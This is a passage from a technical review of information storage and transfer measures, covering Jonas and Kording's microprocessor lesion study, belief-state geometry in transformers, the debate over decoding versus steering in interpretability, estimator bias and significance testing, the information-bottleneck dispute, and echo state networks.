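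An observer who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Therefore I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. For example, if a stage copies a fair bit with a 10% chance of error, its output carries 0.531 bits of information about the original bit. If a second stage copies that output with the same chance of error, its own output carries only 0.320 bits.

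Later stages therefore cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones, although an animal's recognition of what the picture shows happens in those later stages. Similarly, the two inputs of an XOR gate together give 1 bit about whether they differ, and the gate's output gives the same 1 bit. The gate puts the answer on a single wire, so a reader no longer has to combine two signals to get it, but the amount of information does not reflect this change.

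Useful processing can destroy most of the information about the answer. The starting row of the majority-vote automaton determines which value is more common, so it gives 1 bit about the majority. Suppose the rule settles to the right value 70% of the time and to the wrong one 30% of the time, whichever value is in the majority. The final row then gives only 0.12 bits. The rule is still useful because every cell in the final row is right 70% of the time, whereas a single cell in the starting row gave almost no indication of the majority.

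The inequality applies only when all the information reaches the later stage through the earlier one. At a given position, a later layer of a transformer can hold more information about the text than an earlier layer, because attention heads bring in information from other positions. The inequality also does not limit transfer entropy, which counts information that is new to the target, wherever it originated. Researchers who measure only transfer avoid this limit, but they learn only how much information is transferred, not what it is about.

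### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

These arguments concern what amounts of information could show in principle. Jonas and Kording tested a range of methods in practice by applying them to a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy of modules, in which the arithmetic unit consists of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. For each module, an engineer can state how the outputs depend on the inputs. Jonas and Kording took this kind of account as the standard for understanding the chip.

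Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor running ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated every switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. They then lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. A transistor is part of something like an adder, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to follow the usual logic of lesion studies and call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call the causal relationship between transistor and game "incredibly superficial" and expect it would not carry over to other games.

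The lesion result also shows that intervening on a system, rather than only measuring correlations, may not be enough to explain its function. The experimenters had perfect control over every component and established true causal effects, but they did not learn what any transistor does.

To apply Granger causality, the linear relative of transfer entropy, they averaged the switching within five regions of the chip. Two belonged to the decoder, and the others contained the status bits, the registers (small stores for numbers) and the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic). The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. However, it wrongly indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence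 on the registers during Pitfall. The table gives the results of the other methods.

| Method | Result | What the design of the chip shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including transistors that hold a state and transistors that act as inverters | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
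| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in neurons | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity by region | Brain-like rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes instructions |

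Several methods found true facts, but Jonas and Kording judged that the approach had failed because none of the results led towards the chip's hierarchy of modules. The games also engaged many computations at once, so no result could be tied to a single operation. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated one known operation, and that a researcher who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

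The study is weaker evidence against measuring storage and transfer in particular, because Jonas and Kording did not measure either quantity for single transistors, and averaging over regions discards most of the detail in a map of local values. A better method might have found more of the true connections, although transfer entropy reported many false ones in the evolved circuits even with every neuron recorded. But a more accurate list of connections would not have been enough, because Jonas and Kording already had the complete wiring diagram, which made the simulation possible, and their analysis of it did not reveal how the chip works.

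They also accept that a brain differs from a processor in its components, speed and origin, and advise caution in generalising. But they see little reason to expect these methods to be more informative about brains.

### Ruling out algorithms

Wibral and colleagues can accept most of this criticism, because they claim only that storage and transfer provide a "footprint" of the algorithm. The footprint links the physical level to the algorithmic level in Marr's scheme and narrows the choice among algorithms that a researcher has already thought of.

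A device receives seven random bits and then has to report whether the number of 1s was odd. One algorithm keeps a running answer in a single unit and flips it whenever a 1 arrives. Another writes each bit into a separate cell and examines all the cells at the end. Both algorithms transfer 1 bit at each step, but they differ in storage. By the time the seventh bit arrives, six of the separate cells store 1 bit each, while the unit with the running answer stores 0 bits, as in James and colleagues' two-series exclusive-or system. A researcher can therefore rule out the running answer by measuring several bits of storage, or the separate cells by measuring none.

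We cannot conclude from the same numbers that the device keeps a running answer, because a unit that only copies each incoming bit would produce them too. Measuring synergy rules out the copying unit, but not one that flips on every 0 instead of every 1. That unit gives the wrong answer every time, because seven bits with an odd number of 1s have an even number of 0s, and vice versa.

The footprint therefore works well for choosing between a few definite proposals, as in the test for prediction errors in visual cortex, but it does not supply the proposals. Jonas and Kording similarly write that a hypothesis with the right structure would be fairly easy to test, but that the set of possible models of the brain is "unbelievably large".

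### Predictive states

Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, recovers the states that a predictor has to distinguish and the transitions between them, as well as the amount of information the states hold. Two pasts belong to the same state, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A process's ε-machine is the diagram of these states, with arrows labeled by each transition's symbol and probability.

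The sequence that flips 10% of the time stores as much information as the one that flips 90% of the time, but their diagrams differ. In the first, each state usually leads back to itself, and in the second, each usually leads to the opposite state. The diagrams also show which symbols occur, while Shannon's quantities depend only on the symbols' probabilities. Suppose one source repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR, and another repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XNOR. Swapping 0 and 1 turns either source into the other, so every Shannon quantity is the same for both. Their diagrams have the same shape, but different symbols on some of the arrows.

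Prediction requires more than a model of the source, because the predictor also has to work out which state the source is in. Suppose a source has hidden states and emits a symbol each time it moves between them, an arrangement called a hidden Markov model. An observer who knows the model but cannot see the state has a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. When the symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule updates the belief η to

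η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose a source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the position gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now believes that a random bit comes next with probability ⅔ and a 0 with probability ⅓. If a 0 follows, the two possibilities become equally likely, so the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. An observer who sees 0 and then 1 instead knows that a random bit comes next. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next symbol, but only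 the second knows that the symbol after it will be 0.

The belief state gives as much information about the future as the whole past does, which is the most the data-processing inequality allows. Computing it is useful because it discards everything about the past that does not help with prediction.

### Belief states inside transformers

Networks that predict well might contain these belief states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small transformer that learned to predict sequences from Mess3, a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the source is in one particular state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern in the triangle, which the researchers could calculate before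 looking inside the network.

They then recorded the 64 numbers that represent each token in the final layer and used linear regression to find the combinations that best matched the correct beliefs. The result closely resembled the fractal. This pattern appeared gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the pattern.

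A second source emitted two random bits and their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token, so a network that represented only its next prediction would not need to distinguish them. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but fitted distances between next-token predictions much worse (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared in all the layers combined but not in any single layer.

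This answers part of the sceptic's case. The theory predicted a particular arrangement of states, and therefore what the network's activity should represent. Measuring the amount of information stored or transferred could not have predicted this. But the researchers knew the source and fitted the regression to the correct answers. They also note that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that their sources had only three to five hidden states.

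*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) later found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers, while untrained networks fitted it poorly. One source of training data could be generated by a single quantum bit but not by any classical model with finitely many hidden states. Networks trained on it represented the quantum bit's few dimensions, although they ran on ordinary computers. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for the constraints of attention, and used them to predict attention patterns and the geometry of intermediate representations.

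A single belief about everything relevant to a page of text would need far more dimensions than a network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources so that each token encoded one symbol from each. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The trained transformer used about 10, although nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations. When the researchers linked the sources so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

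### Decodable information and used information

A regression that recovers beliefs from a network's activity shows that the activity contains information about those beliefs, but not that the network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the original Mess3 network from 2024 uses this information. As in the 2024 study, they fitted a regression without a penalty on large weights. It recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but using it to shift the network's activity from one belief towards another hardly changed the output.

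The explanation lies in how regression chooses its weights. If we describe the activity by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies gets an enormous weight if it has even a trace of covariance with the belief. In the Mess3 network, 92% of the squared weight fell on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which had almost no effect on the output.

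With a penalty, the regression recovered the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, and its picture of the triangle was visibly distorted. But moving the activity along the directions it found changed the output mostly as the new belief required, and the remaining error was about a hundredth of what it had been without the penalty. So the network does use something close to the belief, but not the part of its activity that gave the clearest picture. Mess3 is also a lenient test because its next-token probabilities and its beliefs determine each other, so steering one can't be distinguished from steering the other. The source with the 36 belief states would be a harder test, but Emneby and colleagues did not use it.

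Large pre-trained models give a more mixed result. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, which the language models had to infer from context. The researchers could decode the correct beliefs from Qwen-3-1.7B, with the same fractal shape. In its earliest layers, however, they could decode beliefs even where replacing the activity did not steer the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, they could decode the beliefs, but such replacements failed. The representation with the strongest effect across their settings was a weighted summary of the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal prediction with a short window and do not update a belief step by step. If so, inferring the algorithm from the fractal alone would have given the wrong answer.

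### What licenses a claim about mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are debating what they can conclude from evidence about a neural network's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network. It cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter test for networks trained on known sources. To pass, a proposed set of discrete states must reproduce the correct transitions on new sequences, and intervening on a state must have effects specific to that state.

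*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several steps that researchers often treat as one. A network may not use the information that an analyst can decode from it, and a component may still have an unknown role even if disabling it affects behaviour. The paper's example is a brain region involved in the song of zebra finches. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit, so the immediate effect reflects disturbance to other circuits as well as the region's own function. The effect of removing an attention head is similarly hard to interpret, because later parts of the network can partly compensate.

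Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation a component performs, then derive what should change, where and when, if they disturb it. They use an experiment on mice preparing a movement to show how comparing disturbances can reveal organisation. Silencing the relevant area in one hemisphere displaced its activity, which then quickly recovered. When the experimenters silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Either hemisphere could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings of undisturbed activity could not have established.

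By this standard, the steering experiments on Mess3 are better evidence than the lesions of the microprocessor. The theory gives the correct output for every belief an experimenter might impose, whereas the lesion study had no prediction about what any particular transistor should do. The standard is much harder to meet for ordinary text, because nobody can write down the correct belief. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, at least for some samples. Three control groups of randomly assembled features failed this test. Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson steered the model, and steering with most candidates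 worked no better than steering with the controls. The corners of that one shape seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but Levinson had no independent labels to check this.

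## Estimating storage and transfer from data

Researchers can calculate storage and transfer exactly for coins and logic gates because they know the probabilities. With a recording, they have to estimate the probabilities first, and if the estimate is poor, the result can depend more on the estimation method than on the system. Estimation is hardest with long histories, which were necessary to separate storage from transfer in the cellular automata.

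### Counting configurations

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, estimates probabilities by counting. For two binary series, it records the target's next value, the target's last k values and the source's latest value at every step. It then divides the count of each combination by the number of steps, N, and puts these estimated probabilities into the formula for transfer entropy.

With 16 past steps, each observation has 18 binary digits, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible configurations. Lizier and colleagues could use 16 steps because 10,000 identical cells over 600 time steps gave them about 6 million observations, an average of 23 per configuration. A single recording of 10,000 steps would leave at least 96% of the configurations unobserved.

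The storage estimate is then badly wrong. Suppose the target's value at each step is an independent fair coin toss, so its true storage is 0 bits. There are 65,536 possible histories of 16 steps, and most of those in the recording occur only once. When a history occurs only once, the value that follows it has an estimated probability of 1. The estimated storage is therefore about 0.93 bits.

Shorter histories reduce the problem without removing it, because a small sample looks more predictable than its source. Ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads, so the entropy calculated from them is usually below 1 bit. For a variable with m equally likely outcomes, the average shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits. Transfer entropy combines four entropies:

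T(Y→X) = H(X′,X⁽ᵏ⁾) + H(X⁽ᵏ⁾,Y) − H(X⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(X′,X⁽ᵏ⁾,Y).

The table gives the shortfall in each for two unrelated binary series with 10 past steps and 10,000 samples.

| Entropy of | Possible configurations | Average shortfall (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next value and target's past | 2,048 | 0.1024 |
| Target's past and source | 2,048 | 0.1024 |
| Target's past | 1,024 | 0.0512 |
| Next value, target's past and source | 4,096 | 0.2048 |

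The errors add up to −0.1024 − 0.1024 + 0.0512 + 0.2048 = 0.0512 nats, or about 0.07 bits of estimated transfer between unrelated series. This is as large as the average transfer that Lizier and colleagues measured in rule 110.

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derives the general formula. If each series has c possible values and the analysis includes k past steps of the target and m of the source, the bias is about

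cᵏ(cᵐ − 1)(c − 1) / (2N) nats.

The bias is inversely proportional to the length of the recording but grows exponentially with the length of the history. The formula assumes that every configuration occurs many times. In this example each occurs only two or three times on average, and the actual bias for fair coins is closer to 0.1 bits.

### Testing against chance

Transfer entropy estimated from unrelated series is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) showed that for a broad class of models the estimate is equivalent to a standard statistic that compares how well a model fits the data with and without the source. If there is no transfer, 2N times the estimate in nats approaches a chi-squared distribution as the recording gets longer. In the example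 this distribution has 1,024 degrees of freedom, so chance should produce more than 0.079 bits only 5% of the time. But the recording is too short for the approximation to hold. Unrelated coins average nearly 0.1 bits, so this test would give a false positive almost every time.

Surrogate data avoid the approximation. The researcher shuffles the recording to break the relation between source and target, estimates transfer entropy again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled recordings that give an estimate at least as high as the real one. The real and shuffled recordings have the same length and go through the same estimator, so their estimates have roughly the same bias.

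The shuffling must break only that relation. If the researcher shuffled the target's values one by one, the target would also lose its dependence on its own past. In *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014) shuffle the order of the target's trials in experiments with many repeated trials. The source from trial 3 might then be paired with the target from trial 8, while each series stays intact within its trial. This takes a lot of computing time. They estimated that analyzing magnetic brain recordings from 15 people, in one experimental condition, would take 8,200 hours with earlier software. Running the calculations in parallel on a graphics card cut the time by a factor of 50.

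Kirkley's alternative, the reduced transfer entropy, needs no shuffling. It treats the target as a message to a receiver who already knows the target's past and the source. The sender first has to state how often each next value followed each past, and ordinary transfer entropy leaves out the bits this takes. Suppose one past of a binary target occurred ten times. The number of 1s that followed it can be anything from 0 to 10, so stating it takes log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits. If a binary source splits the ten occurrences into two groups of five, the sender has to state two numbers between 0 and 5, which takes 2 × log₂ 6 = 5.2 bits. Using the source shortens the message only if it saves more than the extra 1.7 bits on the ten values themselves. The reduced transfer entropy is the bits saved on the values minus the extra bits for the counts, and a negative result means there is no evidence of transfer.

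Kirkley tested both measures on simulated binary series with three past steps. When heavy noise left almost no relation, the plug-in estimate was still about 35% of its maximum possible value in series of 100 steps and about 5% in series of 1,000 steps. The reduced measure was negative in both cases. As the series got longer, weaker and weaker relations became significant in a shuffling test, while the reduced measure's results hardly changed. Kirkley regards this stability as an advantage. It may also make the reduced measure miss weak influences, which are easier to detect in longer recordings.

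The choice of test can greatly change how many links a study finds. Kirkley analysed hourly air quality at 18 stations in Hong Kong during April 2025. There are 306 ordered pairs of stations, so a 5% threshold would produce about 15 false links even if no station's air helped to predict another's. The shuffling test found 93 links at that threshold and 32 after correcting for the number of tests. The reduced transfer entropy found 20. Nobody knows the true number, so the smallest network is not necessarily the most accurate.

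### Nearest neighbours

Voltages and other continuous signals rarely repeat a value exactly. A researcher who wants to count configurations has to sort the values into bins, and the result depends on the width of the bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances instead. Data points crowd together where the probability is high, so the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours indicates the probability there. To estimate the mutual information of X and Y from N pairs of values, a researcher follows four steps:

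1. Plot each pair as a point with coordinates x and y.
2. For each point, find the distance d to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 4 (here k counts neighbours, not past steps). The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
3. Count the points whose x lies within d of this point's x, whatever their y, and call the number n_x. Count n_y in the same way.
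4. Average over all points, using I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are closely related, points that are close in x are also close in y, so n_x and n_y are hardly larger than k and the estimate is high. If they are unrelated, many points that are close in x are far apart in y, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero.

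Using the same distance d, taken from the plane, to estimate the entropies of X, of Y and of the pair makes most of their errors cancel. Estimating each entropy separately with the same k would be simpler, but the k-th neighbour is farther away in the plane than along the x axis alone, so each estimate would average the probability over a different distance and the errors would not cancel. In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found no detectable bias for independent variables with any distribution they tried, although they could not prove that the bias is always zero.

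The estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), because the k − 1 nearest points always lie within d in both coordinates. With 1,000 points and k = 4, this limit is 8.2 bits, even if Y is an exact copy of X and the true mutual information is infinite.

To estimate transfer entropy, the researcher searches for neighbours in a space whose coordinates are the target's next value, its past values and the source's past values. The researcher then counts the points within the same distance in three smaller spaces: the target's past alone, the target's past with its next value, and the target's past with the source's past. *JIDT* describes this as the best available method for continuous data. It compares the method with kernel estimators, which count the points within a fixed distance and are sensitive to the choice of distance, and with permutation methods, which keep only the rank order of successive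 values and can mislead when the size of the values matters.

The nearest-neighbour method assumes that the probability density is constant out to the k-th neighbour. A long history adds many coordinates, which puts even the nearest neighbours far away, so the assumption is less likely to hold. This is the equivalent, for continuous signals, of the problem of empty configurations.

### Choosing the history

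Using too short a history causes a different error, which more data does not correct. Suppose that X repeats its value from two steps earlier, with a 10% chance of flipping, and that Y copies X one step late. Y has no influence on X. But if the analysis includes only one past step of X, it gives 0.531 bits of transfer from Y to X and no storage in X, because Y's previous value is the older value of X that the analysis left out. With two past steps, it gives 0.531 bits of storage and no transfer.

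Wollstadt and colleagues use a pendulum to illustrate the choice of how much history to include. If only the pendulum's position is recorded, we cannot tell from a single value at its lowest point whether it is still, moving left or moving right, but we can tell from two successive values. For real signals, they choose the number and spacing of the target's past values that best predict its next value. They acknowledge that many systems would strictly need an infinite history when only one of their variables has been recorded, but argue that a finite one is usually a good approximation. The history therefore has to be long enough that storage is not mistaken for transfer, but short enough for the amount of data in the recording.

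Pooling observations over time also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, which neuroscientists call stationarity. Suppose two unrelated coins both land heads 90% of the time in the first half of a recording and 10% of the time in the second half. Pooling the two halves gives 0.32 bits of mutual information between the coins and, with one past step, a transfer entropy of 0.09 bits in each direction. An unrecorded common driver that switched once between two states would produce the same numbers. A longer history reduces the false transfer here, because the target's own past makes it easier to infer which half of the recording each observation comes from.

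Surrogate tests can miss this error. If the analyst shuffled the individual values of one coin, the surrogates would lose the shared change halfway through, and the 0.09 bits would look significant. To avoid the error, Wollstadt and colleagues pool over trials instead of over time. If experimenters present the same stimulus hundreds of times, they have hundreds of samples from 200 milliseconds after the stimulus and can estimate probabilities for that moment alone. When there are too few trials, Wollstadt and colleagues also pool over a short window of time. The method requires conditions to stay the same across trials, so it does not correct for a subject who becomes tired.

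### Sampling rate and continuous time

The time between samples affects storage and transfer differently. *Characterising information-theoretic storage and transfer in continuous time processes* demonstrates this with a signal that random noise constantly disturbs while it drifts back towards zero. If κ is the speed of the drift and Δt is the time between samples, its active information storage is

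A = −½ ln(1 − e^(−2κΔt)) nats.

The table gives the result for a drift of κ = 1 per second.

| Time between samples | Active information storage (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.10 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.23 |
| 0.01 seconds | 2.83 |
| 0.001 seconds | 4.48 |

The signal is the same in every row. Successive samples become more alike as the time between them shrinks, so the current value predicts the next one more precisely, and storage increases without limit. Two laboratories that sample the same brain area at different rates would therefore report different amounts of storage. Transfer entropy per step shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter, but dividing it by the step length gives a rate in bits per second that approaches a fixed value.

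The paper proposes dividing storage into two parts. Instantaneous predictive capacity is what the current value alone predicts, and it accounts for the unlimited growth. Active memory utilisation is what the earlier past adds and, like transfer entropy, it has a stable rate. In the drifting signal, memory utilisation is zero because the earlier past adds nothing once the current value is known. For spike trains, memory utilisation changes smoothly between spikes and jumps when one arrives. Working in continuous time also removes the need to choose time bins, which is why Shorten and colleagues used a continuous-time estimator for their neuron cultures.

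Sampling too quickly or too slowly can make transfer entropy harder to estimate. Covering 100 milliseconds of history takes 10 past steps at 100 samples per second but 100 steps at 1,000 samples per second, which makes the counting problem much worse. Slow sampling can place a cause and its effect in the same sample, so that the source's past no longer predicts the target. Wollstadt and colleagues reduce the number of source values they need by estimating the delay between source and target. They calculate transfer entropy for a range of delays and keep the one that gives the highest value, which in theory is the true delay.

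### Neural estimators

Instead of counting or measuring distances, some researchers now train a neural network to do the estimation. They use a formula by Donsker and Varadhan for the divergence between two probability distributions P and Q, a measure of how different the distributions are:

D(P‖Q) = max over f of { E_P[f] − ln E_Q[eᶠ] }.

Here f is any function that assigns a score to each observation, and E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. The network serves as f. Training it to give high scores to observations from P and low scores to observations from Q raises the expression towards the true divergence.

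In *TREET*, Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024) apply this to transfer entropy with two transformers. One receives the target's past together with either its true next value or a random value, and learns to tell them apart. The other does the same but also receives the source. Transfer entropy is the difference between the two divergences, which measures how much the source helps in recognising the true next value. They prove that, for stationary processes, the estimate converges to the true value as the data increase, if the networks are flexible enough. The proof does not show how close the estimate is for a recording of a given length.

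One test of the transformer estimator used a simulated communication channel whose noise partly repeats after 100 steps. The channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information, was known. With 130 past steps, the transformer's estimate of the capacity was 5.0% off. With 90 steps, too few to include the repetition, it was 26.9% off. DINE, an earlier estimator built on a recurrent network, was 17.8% off with 130 steps and 15.3% off with 90. The transformer's advantage over DINE therefore depended on including enough of the past. The test was more favourable than a typical neuroscience experiment because the simulation could supply as much data as the networks needed.

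Luxembourg and colleagues then analysed the sleep-apnoea recording that Schreiber had used. Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing, but they found more from breathing to heart rate for every length of history they tried. This transfer fell as they included more of the heart's past. The two analyses use different estimators, and TREET also includes the source's value at the same moment as the target value being predicted, which Schreiber's definition leaves out. Either difference might have reversed the direction. Both results came with a plausible physiological explanation, so having one is not enough to show that an estimate is right.

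### A limit on certified information

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose that a method promises, whatever the distribution of the data, that the true mutual information is at least the number it reports, with 99% confidence. Then from N samples (at least 50), it will almost never report more than

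2 ln N + 5 nats.

That is 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample without repeats reveals little about how many outcomes are possible. Suppose every outcome of a source is so rare that none occurs twice in N samples. A second source with only a few hundred times N² outcomes would also be unlikely to produce a repeat, so the two samples would look the same. The second source's entropy is at most the logarithm of its number of outcomes, which is 2 ln N plus a constant. A guaranteed lower bound on entropy must hold for both sources, so it cannot exceed this value. The same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information, because mutual information never exceeds entropy.

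For methods based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, McAllester and Stratos give a stricter limit of ln N nats, or about 13 bits for 10,000 samples. The limit arises because the average of eᶠ can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample, and any guarantee has to allow for them. They also found an error in a published proof that such a method needs only a moderate number of samples.

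These limits matter for large populations of neurons and for the layers of artificial networks, which may contain many bits about their inputs. They hardly affect a single binary neuron, because it cannot store or receive more than 1 bit per step. The limits apply only to guarantees that assume nothing about the data, so a researcher who knows the form of the distribution can do better. A method without a guarantee may also be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other.

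### The information-plane dispute

One debate in machine learning depended almost entirely on how information was estimated. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good internal representation keeps the information about the input that is relevant to the answer and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this in 2017 by tracking each layer T of a network during training. They plotted the layer's information about the input, I(X;T), against its information about the correct answer, I(T;Y), in a diagram called the information plane. They found a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase, in which layers lost information about the input, as Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) recount in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*. Supporters of the theory attributed the network's ability to handle new examples to compression.

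The true value of I(X;T) cannot behave this way in a network of the kind they studied. The input determines the network's activity, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). As long as no two inputs produce exactly the same activity, H(T) equals H(X), so training cannot change it. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite. Goldfeld and colleagues proved this for networks with one-to-one activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that keeps a unit's output between −1 and 1.

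The compression came from sorting the activity into bins. For example, a unit might have eight equally likely inputs, −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, with its output sorted into bins of width 0.5. The estimated information, in bits, changes as training increases the unit's weight. ReLU, another common activation function, replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Activation function | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.12 | Weight 1 | True information at every weight |
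|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |

With tanh, a small weight puts all the positive outputs in one bin, a moderate weight spreads them over two, and a large weight pushes them close to 1, where they share a bin again. The estimate rises and then falls, which looks like a fitting phase followed by compression, although the true information stays at 3 bits. With ReLU, the outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows, and the estimate never falls.

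Saxe and colleagues found the corresponding difference in trained networks, with tanh networks compressing more than ReLU networks. Networks that did not compress could still do well on new examples, and networks that compressed did not necessarily do better. Training on random batches of examples, which supporters had said caused compression, gave the same accuracy as training on all the examples at once. According to Moldovan and colleagues, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the apparent compression reflects a layer's responses to examples of the same class moving closer together. But mutual information does not depend on the distances between responses, because it stays the same when the values are relabelled.

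Moldovan and colleagues tried to rescue the analysis by measuring transfer entropy between layers, using the order of the training examples as time. They set each neuron's activity to 0 or 1, with about 5% of values above the threshold, and found that transfer entropy fell during each pass through the training data, which they interpreted as fitting followed by compression. But their description suggests that each estimate uses all the examples so far in that pass. If so, the bias of the plug-in estimator, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, would produce a similar decline between unrelated neurons. In a small network they used windows of only 20 examples, in which a typical neuron would be active about once.

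The original claim therefore does not hold as a statement about mutual information in deterministic networks. The proof does not settle whether the clustering that binning detects helps networks to generalise. Researchers are still developing the theory with other quantities. For example, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates it using synergy, so its results also depend on how synergy is defined and estimated.

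## Storage, transfer and how well networks perform

If storage and transfer predicted performance, researchers could judge a network, or a piece of brain tissue, without giving it a task. The main evidence that they might predict it comes from networks near a transition between ordered and chaotic activity, where storage and transfer often both peak.

### Reservoir networks and the edge of chaos

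Most of this work uses reservoir networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. Ordinary training adjusts every connection of a recurrent network, which is slow, and the error signal that guides it fades as it passes back through many time steps. In a reservoir network, the input and recurrent connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the connections to the output, by linear regression. Obst and Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare the recurrent part, the reservoir, to water disturbed by a drop. The ripples hold a record of the drop until they die away, and the output units learn to read it.

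In a common version, the echo state network, the reservoir's activity x and the output o at time t are

xₜ = tanh(W xₜ₋₁ + w_in uₜ) and oₜ = w_out xₜ,

where u is the input, W and w_in are the fixed random weights, and w_out contains the trained weights.

The size of the weights in W determines what happens to a small disturbance. To measure this, researchers run two copies of a network on the same input, change one unit in one copy very slightly, and follow the distance γ between the two states. The Lyapunov exponent is

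λ = (1/k) ln(γₖ/γ₀) for a large number of steps k.

The disturbance dies out if λ is negative, when the network is ordered, and grows if λ is positive, when the network is chaotic. The transition at λ = 0 is called the "edge of chaos". At λ = −0.1, about 5% of a disturbance remains after 30 steps, while at λ = −0.9 practically nothing does.

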